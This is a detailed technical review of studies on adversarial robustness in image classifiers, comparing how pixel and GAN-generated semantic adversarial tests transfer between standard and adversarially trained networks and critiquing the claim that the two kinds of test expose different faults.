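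The similarity was near zero between standard and robust classifiers and clearly positive between robust ones. The robust classifiers' maps concentrated on meaningful parts of the picture, while the standard classifiers' maps looked like noise spread across it. This fits the idea that standard classifiers use many scattered details that robust ones do not.

However, the similarity was also near zero between pairs of standard classifiers. If standard classifiers share fragile features, as Ilyas and colleagues argue, the maps do not show it. This may be because a map records sensitivity pixel by pixel, so two networks could respond to the same kind of texture and still have dissimilar maps.

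Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in systems that answer questions about pictures. They kept the language model fixed and changed only the encoder, the network that converts the picture into numbers. Tests made with a standard encoder fooled systems with robust encoders in at most 0.6% of cases. Tests made with one robust encoder fooled systems with another in 6.0% to 11.8% of cases, not far below the 12.8% to 13.8% rate for direct tests.

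### Does a shared architecture help?

In 2021, Dunn and colleagues reported that tests made for the standard ResNet-50 transferred better, and attributed this to the architecture it shares with the robust classifiers. The result for the matched pair shows that a shared architecture is not enough to make failures transfer. At a budget of 4/255, sharing the ResNet-50 architecture could have raised plain PGD's success rate by at most 0.4 percentage points.

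A shared architecture could still help at larger budgets. The results of Awad and colleagues at a budget of 16/255 allow a rough check with related networks. A standard DenseNet-201 was 8.45% accurate on tests made for a smaller standard network of the same family, DenseNet-121, and 15% to 34% accurate on tests made for standard networks of three other families. The shared family clearly made the tests more effective. This advantage disappeared when the DenseNet-201 was robust. It was then 46.60% accurate on tests from its own family and 43.50% to 48.70% on tests from the others.

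Vision transformers were an exception. A robust ViT-Base was 48.30% accurate on tests made for a small standard vision transformer, compared with 53% to 57% on tests made for the other standard networks. A shared architecture can therefore make tests slightly more likely to fool a robust classifier, but the effect is inconsistent.

In the same experiment, the standard EfficientNet-B0 produced the most effective tests of the four standard sources for seven of the eight robust receivers, so EfficientNets are not generally poor sources either. Other possible causes of the 2021 difference of about 20 points include the way EfficientNet-B4 was trained and the size of the pixel changes needed to fool it. The experiment did not vary these separately.

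### Why robust sources can produce more transferable tests

In several experiments, tests made for robust classifiers transferred better than tests made for standard ones. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) made tests for ResNet-50s that differed only in the L2 budget of their adversarial training. The tests had an L-infinity budget of 16/255 and succeeded only if the receiving classifier gave a particular wrong label.

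With a standard ResNet-50 as the source, 45.9% of the tests succeeded against Xception, a standard convolutional network, and 3.9% against a standard vision transformer. When the source had been trained with a very small budget of 0.1, the rates rose to 77.2% for Xception and 33.4% for the transformer. With a training budget of 1, the rate for Xception fell to 56.1%, while the rate for the transformer rose slightly to 36.0%.

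Springer and colleagues suggest that a slightly robust classifier still uses many of the features that standard classifiers use, but depends less on features unique to it. A very robust classifier, they suggest, ignores so many fragile features that tests made for it do not alter those features. To check this, they altered pictures so that the source classifier responded to each as if it were a different picture, then measured whether other networks did the same. For one standard ResNet, the similarity rose from 0.284 with a standard source to 0.510 with a source trained at a budget of 0.5, then fell to 0.321 at a budget of 5.

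Tests made for the standard ResNet-50, however, did not transfer to robust classifiers, even though the pixel changes were larger than those used to train the robust classifiers. Tests made for more robust sources were much more successful. The best source therefore depends on the receiving classifier, and a standard classifier is a particularly poor choice for finding a robust classifier's failures.

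Robust sources also did better in the four-way comparison by Awad and colleagues. They adversarially trained 36 architectures and selected four small networks as sources and eight larger ones as receivers, using a standard and a robust version of each. Their accuracy figures include pictures that the receivers mislabelled before any change, which makes the robust receivers look more vulnerable than they were. The averages for unaltered pictures allow an approximate correction.

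| Source | Receiver | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Accuracy on transferred tests | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 78.3% | 32.9% | 58% |
| Standard | Robust | 64.3% | 48.1% | 25% |
| Robust | Standard | 78.3% | 26.6% | 66% |
| Robust | Robust | 64.3% | 13.2% | 80% |

After this correction, robust sources have a modest advantage on standard receivers and a very large one on robust receivers. Awad and colleagues attribute this to the features the sources use. In a picture of an ostrich, for example, the robust DenseNet-121 relied on the head, body and legs, while the standard one relied more on feather texture and patches of background. A change that disrupts the ostrich's shape is more likely to affect other classifiers than one that disrupts a particular texture. Awad and colleagues did not measure how general this pattern is.

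These rates are far higher than the 5.6% that Wang and colleagues measured from the robust ResNet-50 to the standard one, mainly because Awad and colleagues used a budget four times as large, 16/255. That was also eight times the 2/255 they had used to train their robust networks, and their search method was designed for transfer. When Wang and colleagues raised their budget to 16/255, average transfer between robust classifiers rose from 5.8% to 37.2%, and plain PGD tests made for a robust Swin-B fooled standard classifiers 78.5% of the time.

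The two-value example shows how both sets of results can be true. A small change that follows the robust classifier's gradient lowers the standard classifier's score without altering its answer, but a larger change in the same direction alters the answer. General distortion of the picture may add to the rates at 16/255, but in both studies failures transferred least often from standard to robust classifiers.

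Tests made for a more robust classifier do not always transfer better. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 classifiers by their accuracy on direct tests and found no consistent relationship with how well tests made for them transferred. The correlations ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, depending on the search method. This is compatible with the rise and fall that Springer and colleagues observed. It also does not contradict the difference between robust and standard sources, because all 68 classifiers had some defence.

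### The weak spots that transferred tests miss

Adversarial training does not remove all sensitivity to small pixel changes. Among the 500 pictures that Wang and colleagues used, tests made on the robust ResNet-50 itself fooled it on 161, while tests made on its standard counterpart fooled it on 2. So for at least 159 pictures, some pixel change within the budget fooled the robust model but the transferred test did not.

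The robust classifiers in the 2021 experiment had such weak spots too. The L2-trained one was much less accurate under MadryLab's direct search than on the pixel tests made for EfficientNet-B4, although the two evaluations used different pictures and possibly different budgets.

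## Are robust classifiers weak against semantic changes when tested directly?

In 2020, Dunn and colleagues searched directly for semantic changes that fool robust classifiers, which the 2021 experiment did not do. They used the same two standard and two robust classifiers. The robust classifiers were easier to fool than the standard ones when the search changed coarse features, such as the shape of a building, but much harder to fool when it changed fine features, such as the texture of a brick. Other researchers found that robust classifiers perform poorly on images with fog or unfamiliar backgrounds, but also that adversarial training helps against many changes it was not designed for.

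### Separating coarse features from fine ones

Dunn and colleagues divided BigGAN's 18 layers into three groups of six, because the early layers control coarse features and the later layers control fine ones. They searched for failures by changing one group at a time, and then by changing all 18 layers together.

Each test used a randomly chosen correct label and wrong target label, and the search stopped once the classifier predicted the target. The labels and random numbers were the same for every classifier, so all four started from largely the same pictures, except that a picture was dropped if the classifier mislabelled it before any change.

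They compared the classifiers by the size of the change needed to cause the error. This size is the L2 norm of the changes to the activations, with each change measured in standard deviations of that activation. For example, changing four activations by half a standard deviation each gives a size of √(4 × 0.25) = 1. Later layers contain many more activations than early ones, so a size of 30 in the last six layers does not mean the same as 30 in the first six. Sizes are only comparable between classifiers tested on the same layers.

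The five human judges could say that an altered picture showed the intended object, showed something else, was unclear or showed nothing meaningful. In their plots, Dunn and colleagues counted a search as having found no suitable change if most judges no longer saw the intended object. After the judges rejected faulty seeds, 95 to 161 pictures remained for each combination of classifier and layers.

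### The size of change each classifier withstood

The table shows the mean size of the changes that made each classifier predict the target label. A lower number means the classifier was easier to fool.

| Classifier | First six layers (coarse) | Middle six layers | Last six layers (fine) | All 18 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50, L2-trained | 33 | 21 | 141 | 36 |
| Robust ResNet-50, L-infinity-trained | 29 | 22 | 102 | 35 |
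| Standard EfficientNet-B4 | 97 | 22 | 24 | 36 |
| Standard ResNet-50 | 89 | 4.2 | 7.4 | 4.2 |

For coarse features, the robust classifiers gave way to changes about a third as large as those the standard classifiers needed. For fine features, they withstood changes 4 to 19 times as large. (The text of the paper describes the robust classifiers' sizes for the last six layers as "lower", but this is a slip, as the table and graphs show the opposite.)

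Dunn and colleagues suggest that adversarial training helps with fine features because changes to the last layers alter the pixels only slightly, and may fall within or near the budget used in training. They explain that it does harm with coarse features because a robust classifier has learned to ignore the fine features that standard classifiers mainly depend on, so it relies more on coarse ones, some of which are also unreliable. For instance, a background colour may accompany an object in nearly every training picture, and adversarial training within a small pixel budget does not discourage a classifier from using it.

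The robust classifiers did worse than both standard ones only in the first six layers, which are also the layers that the 2021 semantic tests changed. The results therefore do not show that robust classifiers are worse against semantic changes in general. When the search could change all 18 layers, the robust ResNet-50s withstood changes more than eight times as large as the standard ResNet-50 did. EfficientNet-B4 matched them without adversarial training, which shows that other differences between classifiers can matter just as much.

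The sizes also depend on how well the search works. A search that can change all 18 layers can leave 12 of them unchanged, so an ideal search would never need a larger change with all the layers than with the middle six. But for three of the four classifiers, the mean size was about 36 with all the layers and 21 or 22 with the middle six. The search evidently missed many smaller changes that would have worked.

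Differences in the classifiers' gradients could affect the comparison for coarse features. Wang and colleagues found that robust classifiers' gradients concentrate on meaningful parts of a picture, while standard classifiers' gradients look like scattered noise. A noisy gradient may be a poor guide to changing an object's shape. If so, the sizes of 89 and 97 partly reflect an inefficient search, and the standard classifiers are less resistant than they seem. Dunn and colleagues did not test this possibility.

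### A different result for handwritten digits

Dunn and colleagues repeated the experiment on MNIST with one standard and one robust classifier, using a much smaller generator that they divided into early and late layers. The robust classifier again withstood larger changes to the late layers than the standard one. For changes to the early layers, adversarial training made almost no difference to the results.

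They attribute the difference to the dataset's simplicity. An ImageNet picture has over 1,000 times as many values as an MNIST digit, and a digit has no sky or background objects for a classifier to rely on. Weaker adversarial training could also explain the result. The perturbations used in training were limited to an L2 norm of 0.3, whereas an earlier paper by the same group gave about 1.5 as a typical size for MNIST, so the training may not have changed which features the classifier used.

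### Fog and other artificial corruptions

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, had already found a similar trade-off without a generative model. They treated each picture as a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency patterns change gradually across the picture, like the shading of a sky, and high-frequency ones change from one pixel to the next, like grain. They proposed that adversarial training makes a classifier rely more on low frequencies, which would protect it from noise but make it more vulnerable to gradual changes across the picture, such as fog.

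They tested this on CIFAR-10-C, a set of CIFAR-10 pictures with 15 kinds of artificial corruption at five levels of severity. Nobody chose the corruptions to fool a particular classifier, so the results measure average performance, not the worst case. The table shows some of the accuracies, averaged over the five levels, and how far each is below the same classifier's accuracy on unaltered pictures.

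| Corruption | Standard classifier | Points lost | Robust classifier | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.26% | – | 87.25% | – |
| Fog | 89.97% | 6.29 | 72.63% | 14.62 |
| Reduced contrast | 82.25% | 14.01 | 77.00% | 10.25 |
| Brightness | 94.93% | 1.33 | 87.05% | 0.20 |
| Shot noise | 67.73% | 28.53 | 82.75% | 4.50 |
| Glass blur | 56.77% | 39.49 | 80.17% | 7.08 |

Yin and colleagues present fog and contrast as corruptions that adversarial training makes classifiers handle worse. The robust classifier was less accurate than the standard one on both, but it was also 9 points less accurate on unaltered pictures. When each classifier is compared with its own accuracy on unaltered pictures, the robust one lost fewer points on 14 of the 15 corruptions, including contrast but not fog.

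Which classifier did better overall depends on how the results are combined. The robust classifier had the higher average accuracy, 81% against the standard classifier's 77%. But the field's usual measure divides a classifier's error on each corruption by the standard classifier's error, and on this measure the robust classifier did worse, scoring 108 against 100 (lower is better). This measure gives more weight to corruptions that the standard classifier handles well. On brightness, for example, the robust classifier made more than twice as many errors as the standard one, although the change in brightness barely affected its accuracy.

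An experiment with artificial noise gives clearer evidence about low frequencies. Yin and colleagues added noise with a fixed L2 norm of 8 and varied its frequencies. When the noise contained only the lowest frequencies, the robust classifier made more than twice as many errors as the standard one, and their difference on unaltered pictures can't easily explain a gap that large. The robust classifier did far better than the standard one when the noise was high-frequency.

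Frequency is only part of the explanation. When Yin and colleagues trained a classifier on noise with the same frequencies as fog, its accuracy on the most severe fog fell from 74.29% to 46.26%, so fog differs from random noise in more than its frequencies. Yin and colleagues tested adversarial training only on CIFAR-10, and their ImageNet experiments compared other training methods.

### Searching for the worst fog, snow and distortion

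Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, searched for the most harmful version of each change, as Dunn and colleagues did. They trained 48 classifiers on 100 ImageNet classes and tested them against changes that pixel training does not cover. These included fog, snow, smooth warping of the picture and an overlaid pattern of stripes known as Gabor noise. They also used changes to the compressed form of a JPEG file and pixel changes measured by the L1 norm, the sum of the sizes of the changes to all the values.

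They gave each classifier a score for each kind of change:

score = 100 × (sum of the classifier's accuracies at six sizes of change) / (sum of the best accuracies from adversarial training against that kind of change)

A score of 50 means the classifier was half as accurate as specially trained classifiers. The table gives the mean score over the six kinds of change, with L2 budgets converted to a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

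| Training | Budget | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | – | 86.7% | 14.0 |
| L-infinity | 4/255 | 83.9% | 42.3 |
| L-infinity | 32/255 | 70.8% | 31.8 |
| L2 | 2.4 | 84.7% | 40.0 |
| L2 | 9.4 | 76.8% | 50.7 |

Adversarial training against pixel changes helped. L2 training substantially improved the scores for every kind of change except fog. Larger L-infinity budgets eventually lowered the mean score, which Kang and colleagues interpret as the classifier fitting too closely to one kind of change. Even with the largest budget, though, the mean score was more than twice as high as with standard training.

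In 2020, Dunn and colleagues cited this work as evidence that robust classifiers have little robustness to changes absent from their training. That is fair compared with specially trained classifiers, which scored above 80 on each kind of change, but the robust classifiers still did far better than the standard one.

Adversarial training may help with some kinds of semantic change and harm with others. That would explain two findings that also seem to conflict: it improved robustness to snow and warping but harmed robustness to coarse changes. Kang and colleagues' warping moves parts of the existing picture by a limited distance, and their snow covers small regions, whereas a change to BigGAN's early layers can redraw the object or add new scenery. On fog, Kang and colleagues and Yin and colleagues agree, although Kang's group searched for the worst fog and Yin's used a fixed recipe.

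### Reliance on backgrounds

A background is one of the coarse features on which robust classifiers might depend. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, measured this using about 26,000 ImageNet pictures in which people had outlined the object. They added random noise either to the object or to its background, and compared the accuracies with a measure called relative foreground sensitivity:

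(b − f) / (2 × min(m, 1 − m))

Here b is the accuracy with a noisy background, f is the accuracy with a noisy object, and m is the average of the two. If a classifier is 80% accurate with a noisy background and 60% accurate with a noisy object, the result is 0.2 / (2 × 0.3) = 0.33. A negative result means that noise in the background did more harm than noise on the object. The division makes it fairer to compare classifiers that resist noise to different degrees, which matters because adversarial training makes a classifier more resistant to noise everywhere.

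Robust ResNets had the lowest foreground sensitivity of any group tested, well below standard ResNets. Lower accuracy on ordinary pictures probably doesn't explain this, because every network was at least 90% accurate on this simpler ten-class task. Robust ResNets were also among the networks that lost the most accuracy when the researchers replaced the background with plain grey.

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, tested 20 robust ResNets, half trained with L2 budgets and half with L-infinity budgets. In one experiment, they used pictures whose backgrounds had been replaced, and compared accuracy when the new background came from the same class with accuracy when it came from a random class. A standard ResNet-50 lost 9.7% of its accuracy with random backgrounds, while one trained with an L2 budget of 5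 lost 18.9%. In absolute terms, nine of the ten L2-trained networks lost more accuracy than the standard networks, but only five of the ten L-infinity-trained ones did.

They also tested robust classifiers on photographs from ObjectNet, which shows household objects from unusual angles and in unusual places. The classifiers lost more accuracy than their lower ImageNet accuracy would predict. On ImageNet-C, which adds blur, noise and similar corruptions but leaves the background in place, the drop was only as large as predicted. These results are consistent with a reliance on backgrounds, although the unusual angles in ObjectNet may also have contributed.

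### Why L2 training might encourage this

To explain the difference between the norms, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi analysed a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Some of the features are core features, which determine the correct answer, and others are spurious, meaning that they merely tend to accompany it. For normally distributed data, the average loss under the worst permitted change is

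c₂σ² + (c₁σ + ε‖θ‖)²

where σ² is the model's ordinary average squared error, θ is the list of weights, ε is the training budget, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. Adversarial training therefore favours weights with a small norm. For an L2 budget, ‖θ‖ is the L2 norm of the weights. For an L-infinity budget, it is the sum of their absolute values.

Suppose a core feature and a spurious feature almost always have the same value. A model can put a weight of 1 on the core feature, or 0.5 on each, and make nearly the same predictions. The sum of the weights is 1 in both cases, so L-infinity training favours neither. But the L2 norm falls from 1 to √(0.25 + 0.25) ≈ 0.71 when the model uses both features, so L2 training favours using the spurious one. An L2 adversary has to divide its perturbation among the features, whereas an L-infinity adversary can change every feature by the full amount at once.

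L-infinity training can also favour a spurious feature that varies on a larger scale. If its values are twice as large as the core feature's, a weight of 0.5 on the spurious feature alone gives nearly the same predictions, and the sum of the weights falls to 0.5. The analysis assumes that core and spurious features are completely separate, which is seldom true of photographs.

The two background studies differ on how much the training budget affects foreground sensitivity. The first found little effect. The second, which tested more robust networks, found that foreground sensitivity fell as the L2 budget rose, even on the same set of outlined pictures.

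Reliance on backgrounds may explain part of the weakness that Dunn and colleagues found to changes in BigGAN's early layers, but probably not all of it. L2 training increased this reliance more than L-infinity training did, yet the L2-trained classifier in their experiment withstood slightly larger coarse changes than the L-infinity-trained one (33 versus 29). Since a change to the early layers can alter both the object and the background, the sizes alone do not show which caused the error.

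### Newer generators of semantic tests

Later methods give testers more control over what changes. Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026), in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, introduce Detect, which uses StyleGAN, a generator whose internal values correspond more closely to separate visual features. Detect works as follows:

1. It generates a picture and estimates which internal values most affect the classifier's output.
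2. It changes these values one at a time, in the direction that lowers the classifier's confidence.
3. A model that processes both pictures and text judges whether the changed feature is relevant to the task.
4. If an irrelevant feature has a large effect, Detect records it as spurious. If the feature is relevant, Detect adjusts the change further to find pictures near the point where the classifier's answer switches.

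For example, changing the eyebrows in some pictures made a classifier that detects glasses give a wrong answer, though the eyebrows should make no difference. Chen and colleagues found that convolutional networks tended to rely on local cues, such as other visible traits, while transformers trained with looser supervision relied more on the surroundings. Applying the same procedure to a matched pair of standard and robust classifiers could show which coarse features the robust one depends on. The procedure doesn't separate features perfectly, because changing the glasses may also slightly alter the eyebrows or the shading nearby.

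Christensen, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Neural Network Robustness via Adversarial Pivotal Tuning*, find an input that makes a generator reproduce an existing picture, then adjust the generator's parameters until the reproduced picture fools a classifier. Classifiers that were robust on other benchmarks failed on these pictures. This supports the view that robustness to one kind of change need not extend to another, but it is not a direct comparison of standard and adversarial training.

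### Moving semantic tests between digit classifiers

In *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019) studied on MNIST whether failures found by directly searching one classifier also affect another. Their method does not start from a seed. They first trained a GAN to draw digits on request, then trained its generator further, rewarding it for digits that looked realistic and that a chosen classifier mislabelled.

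The experiments used one standard classifier and five robust ones with mathematical guarantees. Wong and Kolter's classifier, for example, is guaranteed to classify 94.2% of the test digits correctly under any L-infinity change of up to 0.1. The method still found failures in all five, because the guarantees cover small changes to existing digits, not newly drawn ones. Human judges found that 80% of the images made to cause any error in Wong and Kolter's classifier still showed the requested digit.

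Training on such tests did not solve the problem either. Dunn and colleagues repeatedly added 80,000 generated failures to a classifier's training data, then retrained the generator against the improved classifier. After 30 rounds, the generator could still find new failures.

They then took about 20,000 tests made for each classifier and ran them on the other five. The table shows the percentage that also fooled the receiving classifier. A to D are robust classifiers trained with MixTrain, and the numbers in brackets are the L-infinity budgets that the guarantees cover.

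| Source classifier | Wong and Kolter (0.1) | A (0.1) | B (0.3) | C (0.1) | D (0.3) | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and Kolter | – | 20.2 | 18.4 | 9.0 | 60.7 | 16.8 |
| A | 19.5 | – | 14.1 | 13.3 | 55.2 | 4.7 |
| B | 5.2 | 4.8 | – | 1.6 | 57.8 | 2.6 |
| C | 25.8 | 47.6 | 13.9 | – | 67.8 | 12.1 |
| D | 5.9 | 7.3 | 9.4 | 4.3 | – | 1.7 |
| Standard | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 48.0 | – |

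Tests made for the standard classifier fooled four of the robust ones less than 3% of the time. They fooled every robust classifier less often than tests from any other source did, as with pixel tests. On ImageNet in 2021, by contrast, about three quarters of the semantic tests made for standard classifiers also fooled robust ones. Besides using a different dataset, the 2021 tests had to fool the classifier they were made for by a set margin, while the digit tests did not. The failures on digits may therefore have been narrower and less likely to transfer to another classifier.

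Because these figures vary widely, Dunn and colleagues suggested that transfer may depend more on the networks than on the method that generates the tests. The receiving network matters a great deal, since classifiers C and D have the same architecture, but tests from other classifiers fooled C in 1.3% to 13.3% of cases and D in 48.0% to 67.8%. However, the experiment used only one method of generating tests, so it could not measure how much the method matters. It also did not include the error rates on digits from the GAN before its further training, so some of D's errors may come from difficulty with generated digits in general.

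## Do different transferred accuracies show that two methods find different faults?

Besides making a different kind of change, the semantic tests of 2021 altered the pixels far more than the pixel tests did, and some probably no longer showed the object on their label. The larger changes and the wrong labels could each lower a robust classifier's accuracy even if both sets of tests came from the same faults. Label errors alone cannot plausibly explain the 29-point gap for tests made for EfficientNet-B4, but they could account for about half of the 10- or 11-point gap for tests made for the standard ResNet-50.

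### The argument in steps

In the 2021 paper, Dunn and colleagues reason roughly as follows:

1. Adversarial training fixes the faults that pixel tests find in a standard classifier.
2. If the semantic tests came from the same faults, this fix would help equally against them, and a robust classifier would be about as accurate on one set as on the other.
3. The robust classifiers are more accurate on the pixel tests.
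4. Therefore the semantic tests come from different faults.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the premise that tests of the same fault respond the same way to a given fix is doubtful. Its truth depends on what "the same fix" means for two failures. It could mean that some fix works for both, or that every fix that works for one also works for the other.

If two sets of failures count as the same fault when at least one fix removes both, adversarial training can't show whether the faults differ, because another fix might have removed both sets. This definition is also too broad, since replacing the classifier with a perfect one would remove every failure, and all failures would then count as one fault. If instead every fix that removes one set must also remove the other, the 2021 result does show different faults, but so would many trivial differences. For example, if a repair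 made a classifier ignore small changes in brightness but not large ones, a single weakness to brightness would count as two faults.

Dunn's doctoral thesis, *Testing deep image classifiers using generative machine learning*, suggests another way to decide whether two failures share a fault. It describes networks as relying on proxies, features that are easier to learn than the concept that matters and that stop matching it in new situations. Two failures could count as one fault if the classifier relies on the same proxy in both, regardless of how a particular fix affects them. This requires identifying the proxy, which Dunn and colleagues could do for the faults they planted but not for those in EfficientNet-B4.

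### How much did adversarial training fix?

The two robust classifiers mislabel about two in three photographs when a direct pixel search attacks them within their training budgets. This error rate makes robust training look worse than it is, because the classifiers mislabel more than 40% of ordinary photographs without any attack. Among the photographs they label correctly before the attack, the search fools the L2-trained classifier on about 39% and the L-infinity-trained one on about 45%.

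Dunn and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial training does not completely fix sensitivity to pixel changes. They can reply that the argument only requires the robust classifiers to be free of the faults behind their own pixel tests. The robust classifiers' accuracies of 56% and 53% on the tests made for EfficientNet-B4 suggest that most of those faults are gone. The reply is weaker for the tests made for the standard ResNet-50, on which the robust classifiers scored only 36% and 32%.

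Even if the premises are true, an average can conceal a mixture. Suppose that some semantic tests come from the same faults as the pixel tests, and that a robust classifier is equally accurate on both. Suppose also that it fails on every other semantic test. For the EfficientNet-B4 tests and the L2-trained classifier, the shared portion would then have to be

27% / 56% ≈ 48%

of the semantic tests to produce the reported accuracy. The same calculation gives 45% for the L-infinity-trained classifier, and 69% for both robust classifiers on the ResNet-50 tests. These are upper limits, because the shared portion is smaller if the classifier gets some of the other tests right. But they leave room for a large overlap, so the accuracies cannot support the claim that the two sets of faults are "disjoint".

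The robust classifiers were about 20 points more accurate on the pixel tests made for EfficientNet-B4 than on those made for the ResNet-50. If the same faults always gave similar accuracies, these two sets of pixel tests would have to find different faults. Perhaps they do, since the two standard classifiers may have different pixel faults. But this gap is about twice the one between pixel and semantic tests made for the ResNet-50, so transferred accuracy can vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the kind of change.

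### Kind of change and size of change

The semantic tests that Dunn and colleagues measured changed pixels by much more than the budgets used in the adversarial training. The training might therefore have failed against these tests because the changes were large rather than because they were semantic.

Perturbation size alone can greatly change a classifier's accuracy. *Robustness (Python Library)* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) lists the accuracy of several ResNet-50s under direct pixel searches with different L-infinity budgets.

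| Training | No change | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.13% | 0.04% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Robust, trained at 4/255 | 62.42% | 33.58% | 13.13% | 1.53% |
| Robust, trained at 8/255 | 47.91% | 33.06% | 19.63% | 5.00% |

The accuracy of the classifier trained at 4/255 differs by 32 points between the tests at 4/255 and those at 16/255. By the 2021 reasoning, the two sets would come from different faults, although they differ only in perturbation size.

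The changes in the pixel tests may also have been much smaller than those the robust classifiers can withstand, because small changes are enough to fool a standard classifier. Engstrom and colleagues found that an L2 budget of 0.5, a sixth of the budget used to train the L2-trained robust classifier, cuts the standard ResNet-50's accuracy to 3.35%.

For coarse semantic changes, the imbalance is reversed. In 2020, Dunn and colleagues needed coarse changes about three times as large to fool standard classifiers as to fool robust ones. A semantic test made for a standard classifier is therefore likely to change the input much more than a robust classifier can withstand, though not necessarily in the direction that harms it most. If the harm grew in proportion to the size of the change, a change three times as large as necessary would still succeed at an angle of up to 70 degrees from that direction,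 where the cosine is about one third. The harm is unlikely to stay proportional for such large changes, so this calculation is only a rough guide.

In Dunn and colleagues' work, every test had to fool its source classifier by a fixed margin. This makes the two sets of tests comparable in strength only for the source classifier, and a robust classifier may respond quite differently to each.

The results of Awad and colleagues are better evidence against size as the explanation. Their pixel tests, made for standard classifiers, lowered the accuracy of robust ones by only 16 points on average, although the changes were eight times as large as those in training. So large pixel changes made to fool a standard classifier don't necessarily fool a robust one. But these changes were still smaller than the semantic ones, so the results don't rule out size.

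### One fault, two accuracies

A simple example shows how a single fault could produce the pattern of 2021. Imagine a classifier that tells castles from palaces partly by the brightness of the sky, which runs from 0 to 1. For a certain picture of a castle, its score is

score = 1 − w × d

where d is the increase in the sky's brightness and w is the weight the classifier gives to the sky. It answers "castle" if the score is positive and "palace" if it is negative. The only fault is that w is not zero.

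A pixel test with an L-infinity budget of 4/255 can brighten the whole sky by about 0.016, while a semantic test can remove the clouds, which brightens it by 0.3. Suppose w is 100 after standard training and 10 after adversarial training.

| Classifier | Weight w | Score on pixel test | Score on semantic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100 | −0.57 (palace) | −29 (palace) |
| Robust | 10 | 0.84 (castle) | −2 (palace) |
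| Fully repaired | 0 | 1 (castle) | 1 (castle) |

The standard classifier fails both tests, but the robust classifier fails only the semantic one. Over many pictures like this, transferred accuracy would be 100% on the pixel tests and 0% on the semantic tests, a larger gap than any in the experiment. Yet both failures come from the same reliance on the sky, and setting w to zero fixes both.

Adversarial training could also plausibly reduce the weight on the sky without removing it. With any weight below about 64, this classifier labels the castle correctly after every permitted change to the sky. Training within a budget of 4/255 therefore does little to remove a feature that usually helps.

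Real pixel tests are probably not much like the one in this example. Wang and colleagues found that a standard classifier's gradient looks like noise scattered across the picture, so a pixel search seldom brightens the sky evenly. This makes it more plausible that pixel and semantic tests exploit different features, as Dunn and colleagues believe. But the evidence for that comes from the gradients, and the example shows that accuracies could differ even if both tests exploited the same features.

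### The accuracy to expect when no failure transfers

A robust classifier would make mistakes on the semantic tests even if no fault carried over from the source classifier. Suppose it labels 60% of unaltered generated pictures correctly, and 80% of the tests still show the object on their label. If these two things are independent, it should get

0.60 × 0.80 = 48%

of the tests right without any transferred fault. Independence means here that a picture the classifier can recognise is no more or less likely than any other to keep its label. Without that assumption, the figure could be anywhere between 40% and 60%. The calculation also assumes that the classifier never gives the original label to a picture that has stopped showing that object.

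The actual robust classifiers label 57.90% and 55.45% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, which would give expected accuracies of 46% and 44%. They scored 27% and 24% on the tests made for EfficientNet-B4. The L2-trained classifier made 73 errors per 100 semantic tests, but about 54 of these might have occurred anyway, leaving only 19 to attribute to transfer.

Photographs are a poor substitute for the seeds, though, and the 2021 paper does not report how accurate the robust classifiers were on unaltered seeds, but the 2020 experiments give a rough idea. In the search over the first six layers, EfficientNet-B4 gave the intended label to 212 unaltered generated pictures, the L2-trained classifier to 187 and the L-infinity-trained one to 164. All the classifiers started from largely the same pictures, so the L2-trained one recognised about 88% as many as EfficientNet-B4, and the L-infinity-trained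 one about 77%.

If those rates apply to the 2021 seeds, the expected accuracies rise to about 71% and 62%. Transfer would then account for about 44 errors in every 100 tests for the L2-trained classifier, more than twice the earlier estimate. This estimate is uncertain because the number of starting pictures varied somewhat between experiments, but it suggests that the semantic tests caused errors beyond the robust classifiers' usual ones.

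The same uncertainty affects the pixel tests, which seem to barely lower the L2-trained classifier's accuracy when the baseline is its accuracy on photographs. The description of the transfer experiment does not make clear which pictures Dunn and colleagues used to make these tests. If they used BigGAN's pictures, a fair baseline might be nearer 88%, and the pixel tests would have lowered accuracy considerably too.

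### Tests that have lost their label

A semantic change is more likely than a small pixel change to turn an object into something else, so label errors can create a gap in accuracy between the two kinds of test. The next table corrects the 2021 results for this effect. The correction assumes that the labels stayed correct for all the pixel tests and 80% of the semantic tests, and that the robust classifiers had zero accuracy on the other 20%. The corrected accuracy on the semantic tests is then the reported accuracy divided by 0.8.

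| Source classifier | Robust receiving classifier | Pixel tests | Semantic tests | Semantic tests, corrected | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B4 | L2-trained | 56% | 27% | 34% | 22 points |
| EfficientNet-B4 | L-infinity-trained | 53% | 24% | 30% | 23 points |
| Standard ResNet-50 | L2-trained | 36% | 25% | 31% | 5 points |
| Standard ResNet-50 | L-infinity-trained | 32% | 22% | 27.5% | 4.5 points |

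Most of the gap for EfficientNet-B4 remains. It would close only if fewer than half of the semantic tests had kept their labels. The gap for the ResNet-50 shrinks by more than half and would close if 69% of the tests had kept their labels.

The correction may be too large, since a robust classifier might still call a picture a castle after the picture has changed into a palace, and the test would wrongly count this as correct. It is harder to correct for the generator's own mistakes. The human judges in 2020 rejected 54 of the 212 unaltered pictures that EfficientNet-B4 had accepted, and 51 of the 187 that the L2-trained classifier had accepted. Robust classifiers evidently give the intended label to many pictures that people reject, so these pictures need not lower their accuracy much.

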